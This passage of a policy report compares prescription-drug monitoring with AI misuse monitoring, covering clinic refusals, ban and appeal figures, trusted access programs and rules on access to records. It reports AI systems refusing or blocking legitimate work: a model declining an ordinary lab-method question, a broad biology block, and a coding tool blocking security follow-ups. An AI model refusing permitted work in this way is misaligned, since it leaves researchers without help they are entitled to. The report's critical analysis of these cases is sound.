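The contract could then give the reseller the same choice that wholesalers had before the settlement. The reseller could either suspend a flagged user and report the case, or investigate and record the evidence for letting the user continue. The Masters case shows why the reseller should verify a flagged user's explanation, for example by calling a security tester's client, instead of accepting it unchecked, as Masters did with City View's explanation about nursing homes.

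A developer would also have to check that the reseller was honest. Masters' employees reduced orders until the software stopped flagging them, and a reseller could similarly give a flagged user a new code every day. The developer could test for this by opening its own accounts in the app, sending requests that should lead to a report and seeing whether one arrives.

The developer has less power over a dishonest reseller than the DEA has over a pharmacy. A pharmacy that loses its DEA registration can't legally buy controlled substances from anyone, but a reseller that loses one developer's contract can go to another developer.

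### Why counting works better for pills than for prompts

A wholesaler can learn a lot from a pharmacy's totals without knowing any patient's name. If a pharmacy buys 10,000 oxycodone tablets and its records show that it dispensed 6,000, the wholesaler can check whether the other 4,000 are still on the pharmacy's shelves.

The number of requests from an app is a much weaker sign of misuse. Suppose the tutoring app normally sends between 95,000 and 105,000 requests a day. If its 10 misusers send 200 requests each, they add only 2,000, well within the normal variation. But if honest students double the traffic before an exam, a limit like the one at Masters would hold their requests.

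Detecting misuse therefore requires judging the text, which the reseller may not be allowed to read. A company that sells AI software to hospitals or law firms may have promised that its staff will never see what customers write. It could instead run a classifier on each request and keep only the user's code, the time and the type of misuse suspected, which would let it count suspicious requests without storing any prompts. But if user 4471 triggers nine warnings about cyberattacks in a week, a reviewer will have no prompts to read and will have to ask whether the user is an intruder or a security tester.

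## What prescription monitoring cost patients

A doctor who finds a worrying prescription record can ask the patient about it, change the treatment or end it. The wrong choice can harm three groups of patients. Some look like doctor shoppers but have a good reason for seeing several prescribers. Others have ordinary records and real pain, but their doctors have become wary of prescribing opioids to anyone. The third group, people with an opioid addiction, may lose their doctor just when they need treatment.

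Prescribing guidelines, dose limits and doctors' fear of prosecution can cause the same harms as prescription monitoring databases, and they spread during many of the same years. Few studies separate their effects from those of the databases.

### Patients mistaken for doctor shoppers

It isn't clear how many patients doctors have mistaken for doctor shoppers. Picco and colleagues note that little is known about whether doctors who receive an alert can tell possible misuse from complex but proper care. In their records from Victoria, Australia, 18,474 of the 810,092 people who received monitored drugs (2.3%) had at some point used four or more prescribers in 90 days, which was enough to trigger an alert, but those prescribers were usually at the same clinic.

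The researchers also looked at who stopped using so many prescribers. They compared 4,258 people who used that many only before the program began with 14,216 who did so afterward, some of whom had also done so before. People aged 85 or over made up 13.9% of those who stopped and 10.2% of the others. People with chronic pain made up 19.1% of those who stopped and 22.9% of the others.

Probably few of the patients over 85 had been selling their pills. Some may have benefited because their clinic put one doctor in charge of their care, and others may have lost a drug they needed. Some had probably died, since the researchers counted anyone without a later episode as having stopped.

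### Clinics that refuse patients on opioids

The best evidence on refusals comes from *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues, 2019). In 2018, research assistants phoned 194 primary care clinics in Michigan that had said in an earlier call that they were taking new patients. The assistants pretended to be looking for a doctor for their mother and asked whether it was all right that she took opioids for pain. If the clinic wanted details, they said she took two or three 5-milligram oxycodone tablets a day for back pain after a car accident.

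Seventy-nine clinics (40.7%) refused to take her, and 81 were willing to schedule a first appointment. Most of the rest asked for more information and then usually said the doctor would decide about opioids after the first visit. Clinics with more than three practitioners had about three times the odds of accepting her as clinics with one. Lagisetty and colleagues suggest that larger clinics may have more resources to follow time-consuming rules such as database checks. If so, the hassle of following these rules affects which patients get a doctor as well as which prescriptions they get.

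The refusal rate differs from the share of patients who end up without a doctor. If clinics decided independently, a patient who called three of them would have only a 7% chance of being refused by all three (0.407³). Her risk of finding no doctor would be much higher in a town with one clinic, or where every clinic followed the same policy. Even if she got an appointment, the doctor might not continue her prescription.

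*Assessing reasons for decreased primary care access for individuals on prescribed opioids* (Lagisetty, MacLeod and colleagues, 2020) tested whether clinics' willingness to prescribe opioids depended on why a patient had lost her previous prescriber. In this larger study, the researchers called 452 clinics in nine states twice each. In one call, the patient said her last doctor had retired. In the other, she said the doctor had stopped prescribing opioids to her, without saying why. Staff at 43% of clinics said in both calls that their providers would not prescribe opioids, while 32% said both times that they might.

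The other 113 clinics gave a different answer each time. Among these, the odds of being willing to prescribe were 1.83 times as high when the doctor had retired, which corresponds to about 73 clinics willing only after a retirement and 40 willing only after a doctor had stopped prescribing. The difference of 33 is about 7% of all the clinics. Some of the inconsistency may be due to who answered the phone.

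Even a 7% difference matters to a patient mistaken for a doctor shopper. Once her doctor stops prescribing, she has to tell the next clinic, and the mistake affects her care there too.

Neither study shows that databases caused the refusals. Gavin reports in *Pain Patients Who Take Opioids Can't Get in the Door* that clinics in the nine states often blamed new policies, fear of legal trouble or administrative burdens. Michigan required a database check before every opioid prescription, but it also required a form about the drugs' risks and an established relationship with the patient.

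### Patients dismissed instead of treated

A doctor can also dismiss an existing patient. Advisory Board (2017) summarizes a survey in which most medical practices had dismissed at least one patient in the past two years. Of these practices, 78% had done so because a patient broke their rules on chronic pain and controlled substances. Breaking the rules might mean having a suspicious database record or failing a drug test, so the survey doesn't show how many dismissals followed a database check.

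Some prescribers talked about using prescription databases to "weed out" difficult patients or "purge" their practices of them, according to *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids* (Peri, Honeycutt and colleagues, 2024), an overview of earlier reviews. Others responded to signs of misuse by referring patients to psychiatric or pain clinics. The overview doesn't give numbers for either response, and it rates the review behind these findings as having a high risk of bias.

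Dismissing a patient with an addiction may stop one supply of pills, but the patient also loses the doctor best placed to offer treatment. Finding another doctor who offers it can be hard. In the Michigan study, only 23 of the 194 clinics said they prescribed medication for opioid addiction, and at 79 the person on the phone didn't know whether the clinic did. The clinics that offered this treatment were no more willing than the others to accept a new patient on opioids.

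Such difficulties may help explain why KC and colleagues found no significant rise in heroin deaths after mandates in places where addiction treatment was easier to get. Losing a prescription may also lead people to drugs other than opioids. *When regulation disrupts treatment* (Sepulveda, Shegog and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that linked losing access to opioids prescribed for chronic pain with later stimulant use. The study's participants were already at high risk, so the result may not apply to most pain patients.

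### Reducing doses too quickly

Some patients keep their doctor but lose part or all of their dose, which isn't always harmful. *Opioid deprescribing* (Langford and Chiu, 2025) cites evidence that long-term opioids work no better than placebos or other drugs for chronic pain not caused by cancer. When doctors and patients plan a gradual reduction together, patients generally take fewer opioids without having more pain.

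Stopping opioids suddenly is dangerous because the body has become used to them. Picco and colleagues cite research linking abrupt discontinuation to illicit opioid use, overdose and death. Nielsen, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications*, cite studies linking restrictions or discontinuation to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide attempts.

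Studies of dose reduction can exaggerate its harm. If a doctor cuts the doses of patients who have started drinking heavily, those patients will do worse than others even if the cut has no effect, because they were already more likely to overdose.

Patients' accounts leave little doubt that some reductions were involuntary. In *Limits on Rx Opioids Led to Unintended Consequences in Australia*, Anson describes a survey of more than 3,600 pain patients, many of whom said that doctors had reduced or stopped their opioids against their wishes. About 9% said they had turned to illegal drugs. The survey came from a news site for pain patients, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer.

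Databases may not have caused most of these reductions. In 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a voluntary guideline on opioids for chronic pain. According to Langford and Chiu, some policies misapplied its dose thresholds as fixed limits, which encouraged doctors to cut patients off abruptly. They link this to patients losing care, more illicit opioid use and more suicides.

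A database can make such a limit harder to ignore. Victoria's system shows the doctor a red warning when a patient's dose exceeds the equivalent of 100 milligrams of morphine, even if she has only one prescriber and takes every tablet as directed. If the doctor then cuts her dose, it is hard to tell whether the warning or the limit caused the cut.

### Cancer, race, sex and disability

Some mandates exempt cancer patients from the database check, according to *The effect of cancer exemption in mandatory-access prescription drug monitoring programs*, but these patients can still face other obstacles. The Salt Lake City pharmacist who turned away cancer patients had run out of drugs because of a wholesaler's limit. Anson reports that the American Medical Association also said the dose thresholds in the CDC guideline, which is separate from the databases, had harmed patients with cancer or sickle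 cell disease and people in hospice.

The evidence on race is mostly about deaths. Joshi and colleagues found that opioid deaths rose more among Black and Hispanic people than among White people after mandates, but they didn't measure who lost treatment for pain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities Associated With the Use of Opioids* notes that whether the wider fall in prescribing was similar across racial and ethnic groups is still unclear.

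In Victoria, men were somewhat more likely than women to stop using several prescribers, making up 39.6% of the people who stopped and 36.7% of those who didn't. These figures don't show whether men lost more needed treatment or had more unnecessary prescriptions in the first place.

Disabled patients may be more likely to look suspicious, since NarxCare's opioid score tended to overestimate their risk in the pharmacy study. Delays can also be harder on them. Sepulveda and colleagues interviewed 53 adults with epilepsy about managing their condition, including getting seizure drugs that the government classes as controlled substances. One lived more than an hour from the pharmacy and couldn't drive because of the epilepsy. After finally getting a ride, this person learned the pharmacy couldn't release the drug for another three days. A refill restriction caused the delay, not a database check,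 but a patient whose doctor delays a prescription to investigate an alert could face the same problem.

### What happened in Victoria

Two months after Victoria's mandate took effect in April 2020, the Australian government tightened the rules for subsidized opioids, requiring smaller packs and setting stricter conditions for long-term use. Nielsen and colleagues studied both changes together, using hospital records linked to 562 general practices. Each month, they matched people who had received at least two opioid prescriptions in the past six months with similar people who had received none. The opioid group included 179,091 people in total.

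Opioid-related emergency visits had been increasing in the opioid group, then declined after the changes. But this shift did not differ significantly from the comparison group's, so the benefit is uncertain.

Emergency visits related to other substances immediately rose by 11.1 per 100,000 patients a month relative to the comparison group, with a margin of error from about 2 to 20. The opioid group had about 56,000 people in a typical month, so the rise amounted to roughly six extra visits a month. By March 2022, the rate had fallen below its earlier level.

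One possible cause is that doctors switched patients to drugs the database didn't cover. Picco and colleagues cite studies finding that, after the program began, Victorian doctors started more patients on antidepressants, pregabalin (a nerve-pain drug) and tramadol. *Beyond Prescriptions Monitoring Programs* calls this the substitution effect and gives the example of prescribing sedating antipsychotics for sleep instead of a benzodiazepine. The substitute can be riskier or less effective.

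Nielsen and colleagues found no significant change in emergency visits or hospital admissions for self-harm or mental health problems. This is reassuring, but the estimated increase in the trend in self-harm admissions, relative to the comparison group, was very close to significant.

The study was also likely to miss some of the patients who lost the most. It included only people who had contact with a participating practice both before and after the changes, so it could leave out a patient who was dropped by her doctor in 2020 and never found another. Patients left the opioid group within about six months of their last prescription, so the study would not count a suicide attempt made a year after a doctor stopped a patient's opioids. It also excluded people with cancer and didn't measure pain.

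According to Langford and Chiu, one in three Australians with chronic pain reported difficulty getting ongoing opioid prescriptions after the subsidy changes. Victoria's mandate had begun only two months before those changes, so a Victorian patient might have had difficulty because of either policy, or because clinics had reduced their services during the pandemic.

### Which studies isolate the databases

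The studies that best separate the databases from other policies have measured little about patients' lives.

| Study | Cause it examines | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and colleagues | Kentucky's mandate, compared with states without one | Prescribing after emergency visits |
| Picco and colleagues | Victoria's voluntary program, before the mandate and the subsidy changes | Patients with four or more prescribers |
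| Sacarny and colleagues | Reminders to use Minnesota's database, sent at random | Searches and prescribing |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Victoria's mandate and the subsidy changes together | Emergency visits and hospital admissions |
| Lagisetty and colleagues, Michigan | All the reasons a clinic might refuse | Refusals |

The randomized Minnesota trial is the cleanest test of whether seeing a patient's record often led doctors to stop prescribing opioids to that patient. If it did, the reminders should have reduced the supply of opioids. They didn't, and the margin of error for the email about the law rules out a fall of more than about 4%. But the reminders led to so few extra searches that some patients could have lost their prescriptions without noticeably changing the total.

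Even the people affected often can't tell the causes apart. Some drug users Dickson-Gomez and colleagues interviewed blamed doctors' new reluctance to prescribe on media coverage, the punishment of doctors who overprescribed, and the database. A doctor who reads about a colleague losing his license and then sees a red warning on her screen may not know which made her more reluctant to prescribe.

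### When caution helps patients

Patients who didn't need opioids may be better off without them, and the Kentucky study suggests that the hassle of checking mostly didn't stop doctors from prescribing them to patients who clearly needed them.

*Impact of a Mandatory Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (Rasubala, Pernapati and colleagues, 2015) found a larger change at a dental urgent care center in New York. In the three months before the state's mandate, 30.6% of patients who received pain medication got an opioid. The share fell to 14.1% in the first three months studied afterward and 9.6% in the next three. The paper's figures imply that about 1,480 patients received pain medication before the mandate and about 1,460 in the last period, so the dentists seem to have switched to other painkillers rather than left patients untreated. But the study covered one center and had no comparison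 group, so other changes may have contributed.

Checking a record can also make a doctor more willing to prescribe. If a new patient asks for oxycodone and the database confirms her story, the doctor has less reason to refuse. *Healthcare provider knowledge, beliefs, and attitudes regarding opioids for chronic non-cancer pain* reviews 12 interview studies with 271 health workers and finds that tools such as databases and urine tests helped make them willing to prescribe.

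The surveys that Peri and colleagues summarize also found effects in both directions. In one set of studies, 53% of 2,877 prescribers said they had reduced their opioid prescribing after using a database. In a partly overlapping set, 37% of 840 said they had increased it. These figures count prescribers rather than patients, and they don't show whether the prescribers made the right choices.

### Why claims data miss most of the pain

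Most large studies of monitoring use insurance claims, prescription records or death certificates. These show whether a patient filled a prescription, went to the hospital or died, but not how much pain the patient was in. Suppose a mandate leads doctors to stop prescribing opioids to 1,000 patients. Of these, 600 do just as well without them, 390 are in much worse pain and 10 overdose on street drugs. The records will show 1,000 fewer people on opioids and perhaps the 10 overdoses, but they won't distinguish the 390 patients in worse pain from the 600 who do just as well.

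Refusals are even harder to see. When a clinic turns a patient away over the phone, nobody files an insurance claim, so researchers had to call clinics themselves. A patient who gives up looking for a doctor may seem healthier in the data because she has fewer appointments and prescriptions.

Sepulveda and colleagues point out that prescription databases generally don't show unfilled prescriptions or the reasons for a delay. They recommend asking patients directly. One person with epilepsy whom they interviewed requested a refill two weeks early, but the pharmacy couldn't process it because of restrictions on controlled substances and then had to order the drug. The patient waited more than a week, ran out and had two or three seizures. A prescription database would show only a late refill, which could just as easily mean that the patient still had tablets left.

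## Wrongful bans and lost access for legitimate AI users

A customer banned by mistake from an AI service usually suffers less than a patient who loses access to a painkiller. But she may lose paid work or research time, and if she uses the same account for email, she may be locked out of that too. It is hard to tell from published figures how often wrongful bans happen.

### What Anthropic's ban figures show

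Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The latest counts are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in the January 2026 edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
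| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its staff may have become more willing to correct them. The mix of bans may also have changed. The 2025 reports describe only bans for violating the Usage Policy, while the 2026 reports add bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported regions. A user banned for being in an unsupported region may find it easier to prove a mistake than one suspected of fraud.

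None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many honest users it has or how many of them it banned. The 10.6% describes only people who appealed, and they are unlikely to be typical of everyone banned. Honest users could be overrepresented, since a customer with a year of saved work has a good reason to appeal, while someone running a thousand fake accounts may just open more. They could also be underrepresented, since some won't bother to appeal over a free account and a scammer loses nothing by trying.

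If every successful appeal corrected a real mistake in a ban from the same six months, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or 0.37%, were wrong. If Anthropic was also right to reject the other 356,000 appeals, the upper bound is 97%, because all of the roughly 11 million bans that nobody appealed could be wrong. The true share is surely far below 97%, but the published figures don't rule out a share that high.

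Even the lower bound is hard to interpret. Suppose a few operators had opened 11 million of the banned accounts in bulk, and the other 400,000 belonged to individual people. If all 42,000 mistaken bans were of individual people, they would be 0.37% of all bans but 10.5% of the people banned.

Comparisons with other companies don't help much. Maynard's analysis of reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act found that very large online platforms reversed 39.1% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, when 3.3% of appeals at Anthropic succeeded. TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the platform total, and many of their decisions concern posts rather than accounts. A high reversal rate can mean either that a company makes many mistakes or that it takes appeals seriously. OpenAI reports disrupting more than 40 networks, but that can't be compared directly with a count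 of accounts because one network can have many accounts.

### What a random audit would add

A random audit would narrow the range. Suppose Anthropic picked 1,000 of the 11.4 million bans at random and had experienced reviewers investigate each one, whether or not the user had appealed. If they found 50 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. That would mean between 410,000 and 730,000 wrongful bans, roughly 10 to 17 times the number corrected on appeal. At half an hour per account, the audit would take 500 hours.

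The reviewers shouldn't know which accounts Anthropic had banned, because they might defer to the original decision if they did. Anthropic could mix in 1,000 accounts that it hadn't banned and see how many the reviewers would ban. But this second sample wouldn't reveal much about misusers the monitor had missed. If one active account in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, the sample would contain only about one misuser.

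To get a false-positive rate, Anthropic would also have to divide the estimated number of wrongful bans by its number of honest users, which it could estimate from its own records. Some bans would still be hard to judge without asking the customer for evidence, especially if Anthropic never stored the prompts.

European regulators already ask for something similar. The reporting template for very large platforms includes the accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity) of automated moderation, according to Maynard. Anthropic completes the EU's templates for some features of Claude.ai, but notes in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. A template for AI providers could include the results of a random audit of bans, broken down by reason.

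### A mistaken suspension at Google

On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He said the ban came while he was trying to verify his identity, which Google's coding app, Antigravity, required before he could use its models. As Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts and said the ban was unrelated to AI use.

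If that explanation is right, the case is not an error by Google's AI misuse monitoring. It still shows how much harm a false positive can do when one account covers many services. A Google account may hold a person's email and photos, and other websites may send password resets to it. Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that a freeze on his Google payments account had also stopped his advertising and YouTube income.

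Google says it normally responds to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity with a warning and then disables only that service. Some developers were not reassured and suggested opening a separate account to try Gemini. This protects access to their main email account but makes monitoring harder, because an honest customer with several throwaway accounts looks more like someone evading a ban.

Noah's quick recovery may not be typical. Millions of people saw his post, and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised a fix. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

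### Bans after an identity check

In October 2026, some Claude users said that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports for an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, and he had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Others with Russian documents reported similar bans in Georgia and Armenia.

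The user in Georgia published the letter in which Anthropic told him that its automated systems had found many signals of Usage Policy violations and that its staff had confirmed the finding. The letter didn't specify what he had done. Another user appealed without success and could only export his chats.

The cause is unconfirmed. Anthropic hadn't commented when Meduza published its article, and its policy restricts where people can use Claude but doesn't mention citizenship. Some Chinese citizens passed the check even though Anthropic doesn't serve China. Earlier that month, people who used VPNs to reach Claude from Russia and other unsupported regions had also reported blocks, so some of the banned passport holders may have triggered a location check. Russians who passed had no reason to complain online, so the complaints don't show how many did.

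Governments can impose nationality limits too. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026). But no reported evidence connects that directive to the October bans.

Anthropic could test the users' suspicion with its own records. Among everyone it checked in New Zealand, it could compare the ban rates for holders of Russian passports and holders of other foreign passports. If Russian passport holders had a much higher rate even when their accounts showed no other warning signs, the passport would be the likely cause.

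### Blocked work in biology and security

Other honest users keep their accounts but can't do their work. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking several models about a method for finding infections in patient samples. The method uses saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open human cells so that a lab can remove their DNA and sequence what remains.

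Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer the question on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it, and Quick, an expert in the method, scored their reports between 60% and 85%. One of the two best reports cost five cents. One question scored by one grader can't show how often such refusals happen, but here the refusal inconvenienced a researcher without keeping the information from anyone. If she moves her work to another model, the first provider also loses the record of ordinary research that might have helped to clear her later.

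Some blocks on legitimate users are deliberate. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone. An update in August 2026 reduced these switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Health and educational questions benefited most, while professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

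In April 2026, security researchers who develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had begun blocking tasks it had accepted days earlier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that if the tool flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could also block a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start again.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its newer cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allowed searches for software vulnerabilities, so it can't all be credited to a more accurate classifier.

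### Who gets trusted access

Trusted access programs, the main remedy for blocked work, let the provider consider who is asking as well as what they ask. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's program to the checks that banks make on high-risk customers. The three largest US providers all had programs for security work by December 2026.

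| Security program | Who can apply | What the provider checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Identity, the work and basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations that test systems by attacking them | Also proof of professional testing and stricter security |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | An in-depth review with the US government |
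| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity or other trust information, and the defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations doing more advanced work | A separate approval |
| Google: Fairwind | Priority organizations such as governments, hospitals and telecom companies | The organization's security history and ethical record |

Anthropic publishes the most detailed requirements of the three. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* page (2026), a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with security certifications, and evidence of recent work, such as a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions.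 Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

A good public record seems to help researchers get approved. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning and approved that afternoon. Judging from the early members, the writer thought Anthropic looked for published work, credit for finding software flaws, or a security firm with customers.

OpenAI started its cyber defense program in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The Stack reports that Daybreak Blue now relaxes some safeguards on OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red adds a model that OpenAI trained for security work. OpenAI also required individual members to set up a physical security key by September 2026, because a stolen trusted account would be especially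 useful to an intruder. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a small number of approved customers.

Google's program is the most selective of the three. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page lists no route for individuals. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria when it released an earlier restricted security model in July 2026. Google now names the kinds of defenders it favors, but a rejected hospital would still have a harder time working out what was missing than a rejected Anthropic applicant would.

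Access for biology is narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organizations whose research fits their institutional mission and that have controls against misuse by their own staff. OpenAI also offers a separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to approved business customers, and in October 2026 it announced a plan to include labs at US universities. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also began with US participants. Google offers its models to trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

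### Who the programs leave out

These rules favor people with an established employer. A student who wants to become a security tester may need a public record to get the tools required to build one. A self-employed tester can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not Red Team Access, and needs a separate approval to do security work for clients. A biologist without an institution can't apply to OpenAI's biology program. Larger organizations can also spread the paperwork over more staff, much as larger clinics in Michigan were more willing to accept patients on opioids.

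In an October version of its program page, Anthropic said it also considers whether a country's laws could force an organization to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are reasonable, but an honest applicant can do little about either.

Trusted access requires an identity check, so it can't help someone whom Anthropic wrongly banned after such a check. Anthropic (2026) told one customer in a letter that members still encounter some false positives, which they can ask staff to review through a special form. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to withdraw access at their discretion, and OpenAI's biology terms allow it to do so without a refund.

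### Choosing a penalty to match the evidence

A provider can reduce the harm from its mistakes by choosing a milder response when the evidence is weak. A warning takes an honest customer a few minutes to deal with, although it also tells a misuser that someone has noticed. Slowing an account down hinders a relay or a distillation campaign, both of which need a large volume of requests, but does little to stop someone with one dangerous question. Switching the account to a weaker model lets an honest customer keep working. A temporary suspension stops her work while staff investigate, and a ban can also prevent her from using the account again and damage any business that depends on it.

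Suppose a misuser would do 10 units of harm if the provider did nothing. A warning prevents 1 unit, a switch to a weaker model prevents 6, and a ban prevents all 10. The same responses do 0.05, 1, and 20 units of harm to an honest user. The table shows the harm prevented minus the harm done to honest users for every 100 flagged accounts.

| Misusers among the 100 | Warning | Weaker model | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
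| 8 | 3 | −44 | −1,760 |
| 62 | 60 | 334 | −140 |
| 95 | 95 | 565 | 850 |

With 62 misusers, for example, the weaker model prevents 372 units of harm (62 × 6) and harms the 38 honest users by 38 units, for a net benefit of 334. The precision in the first two rows roughly matches that of the earlier example's monitor before and after a second review. Warnings are the best response before that review, and weaker models are the best after it. Bans are the best of the three only when misusers hold more than about 83% of the flagged accounts.

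These figures are invented, and they overstate the ban's benefit because many banned users return. The result also depends heavily on how much harm a misuser could do. If a misuser could do 10,000 units of harm and a weaker model would prevent 6,000, switching every flagged account to the weaker model would be worthwhile even if only one in 6,000 belonged to a misuser. This is the reasoning behind Fable 5's broad biology block. It supports restricting dangerous requests on weak evidence, but not banning everyone who makes one, since blocking the request alone may prevent most of the harm.

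Penalties should also target the right people. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so a tutoring company could get a warning because of a few pupils. Anthropic can also put an entire organization on hold over unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing. That member can request a review, but suspending only the users responsible would be fairer.

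### Notice, reasons and appeals

Users can't easily rebut an accusation if they don't know what it is. The letter to the user in Georgia referred to the Usage Policy only in general terms. If Anthropic had told him that it doubted his location, he could have sent a lease or an electricity bill.

Providers have a reason to be vague, since details would help misusers avoid detection, but they could name the type of violation and the approximate dates without revealing much about how their monitoring works. A security tester accused of a computer break-in could then supply the contract for that week's work. Providers could also tell customers when they switch them to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. A customer who doesn't know about the switch may blame the model for poor answers and never report that the switch was a mistake.

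A banned Claude user appeals by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than normal. In the meantime, users can usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. A mistaken ban does much less harm if the user can retrieve a thesis or a client's code, even if the appeal takes weeks.

According to the letter to the user in Georgia, staff reviewed the automated finding before the ban. The appeal should therefore go to someone who wasn't involved in that review and who can consider evidence from the user.

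Social media users in Europe can take some disputes to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The center made some of these rulings by default because the platform didn't send the disputed content, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often platforms are wrong.

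AI providers could use a similar default for appeals. If nobody reviewed an appeal within two weeks, the provider would reopen the account with a weaker model until someone did. An account could stay closed if there was strong evidence of serious harm, but the provider would have to record that evidence instead of leaving the appeal unanswered.

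## Who may read the records

US courts have spent almost fifty years deciding who may search prescription records. The rules for AI logs are much newer, and so far AI companies and their business customers have written most of them. Both kinds of records cover a long period, which helps a monitor detect misuse but also makes the records attractive to police and other investigators.

### What the Supreme Court allowed

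The main precedent is *Whalen v. Roe*, the 1977 decision that upheld New York's second prescription program. Under a 1972 law, the state health department received a copy of every Schedule II prescription, including the patient's name and address, and entered it on computer tape. Seventeen employees had access to the files, and 24 investigators looked into suspicious cases. The department destroyed the forms after five years, and it was a crime for an employee to reveal a patient's identity.

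Patients and doctors argued that fear of exposure would keep people from getting treatment, and offered evidence that some patients had declined these drugs because they worried about being labeled addicts. The Court accepted that this could happen, but noted that pharmacies had been filling about 100,000 Schedule II prescriptions a month, so the law had not cut off access. It upheld the law unanimously, partly because of the safeguards against disclosure.

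That total doesn't show how many patients stayed away. Later research hasn't settled the question either. Studies of mandates count prescriptions, so they can't distinguish a patient who avoided treatment for fear of the police from one whose doctor refused to prescribe.

### When investigators ask for a patient's file

*Whalen* was about whether a state could collect prescription records, and later cases were about whether federal investigators could search them without a judge's approval. The DEA often uses an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that the agency issues itself.

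Oregon's law required investigators to get a court order based on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the records contained evidence of a crime. Oregon sued over the DEA's subpoenas in 2012, and several patients and a doctor joined the case. In 2014, a federal judge ruled that the subpoenas violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2017. It held that federal drug law overrode Oregon's requirement and that the patients and doctor had no standing to raise their claim, so it did not decide whether the searches were constitutional.

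The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for four New England states and Puerto Rico, did decide that question in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Ricco Jonas* (2022). The manager of New Hampshire's database had refused to give the DEA one person's records without the court order that state law required. The court enforced the DEA's subpoena, relying on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else, such as a bank.

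The main argument against applying the doctrine to prescriptions comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled that police had needed a warrant to get 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company. Phones record their location automatically, people can hardly live without them, and the records reveal intimate details of a person's life. Prescription records are similar in some ways. Patients can't opt out of the database if they need a controlled drug, and the drug may reveal an addiction, a psychiatric condition or a gender transition.

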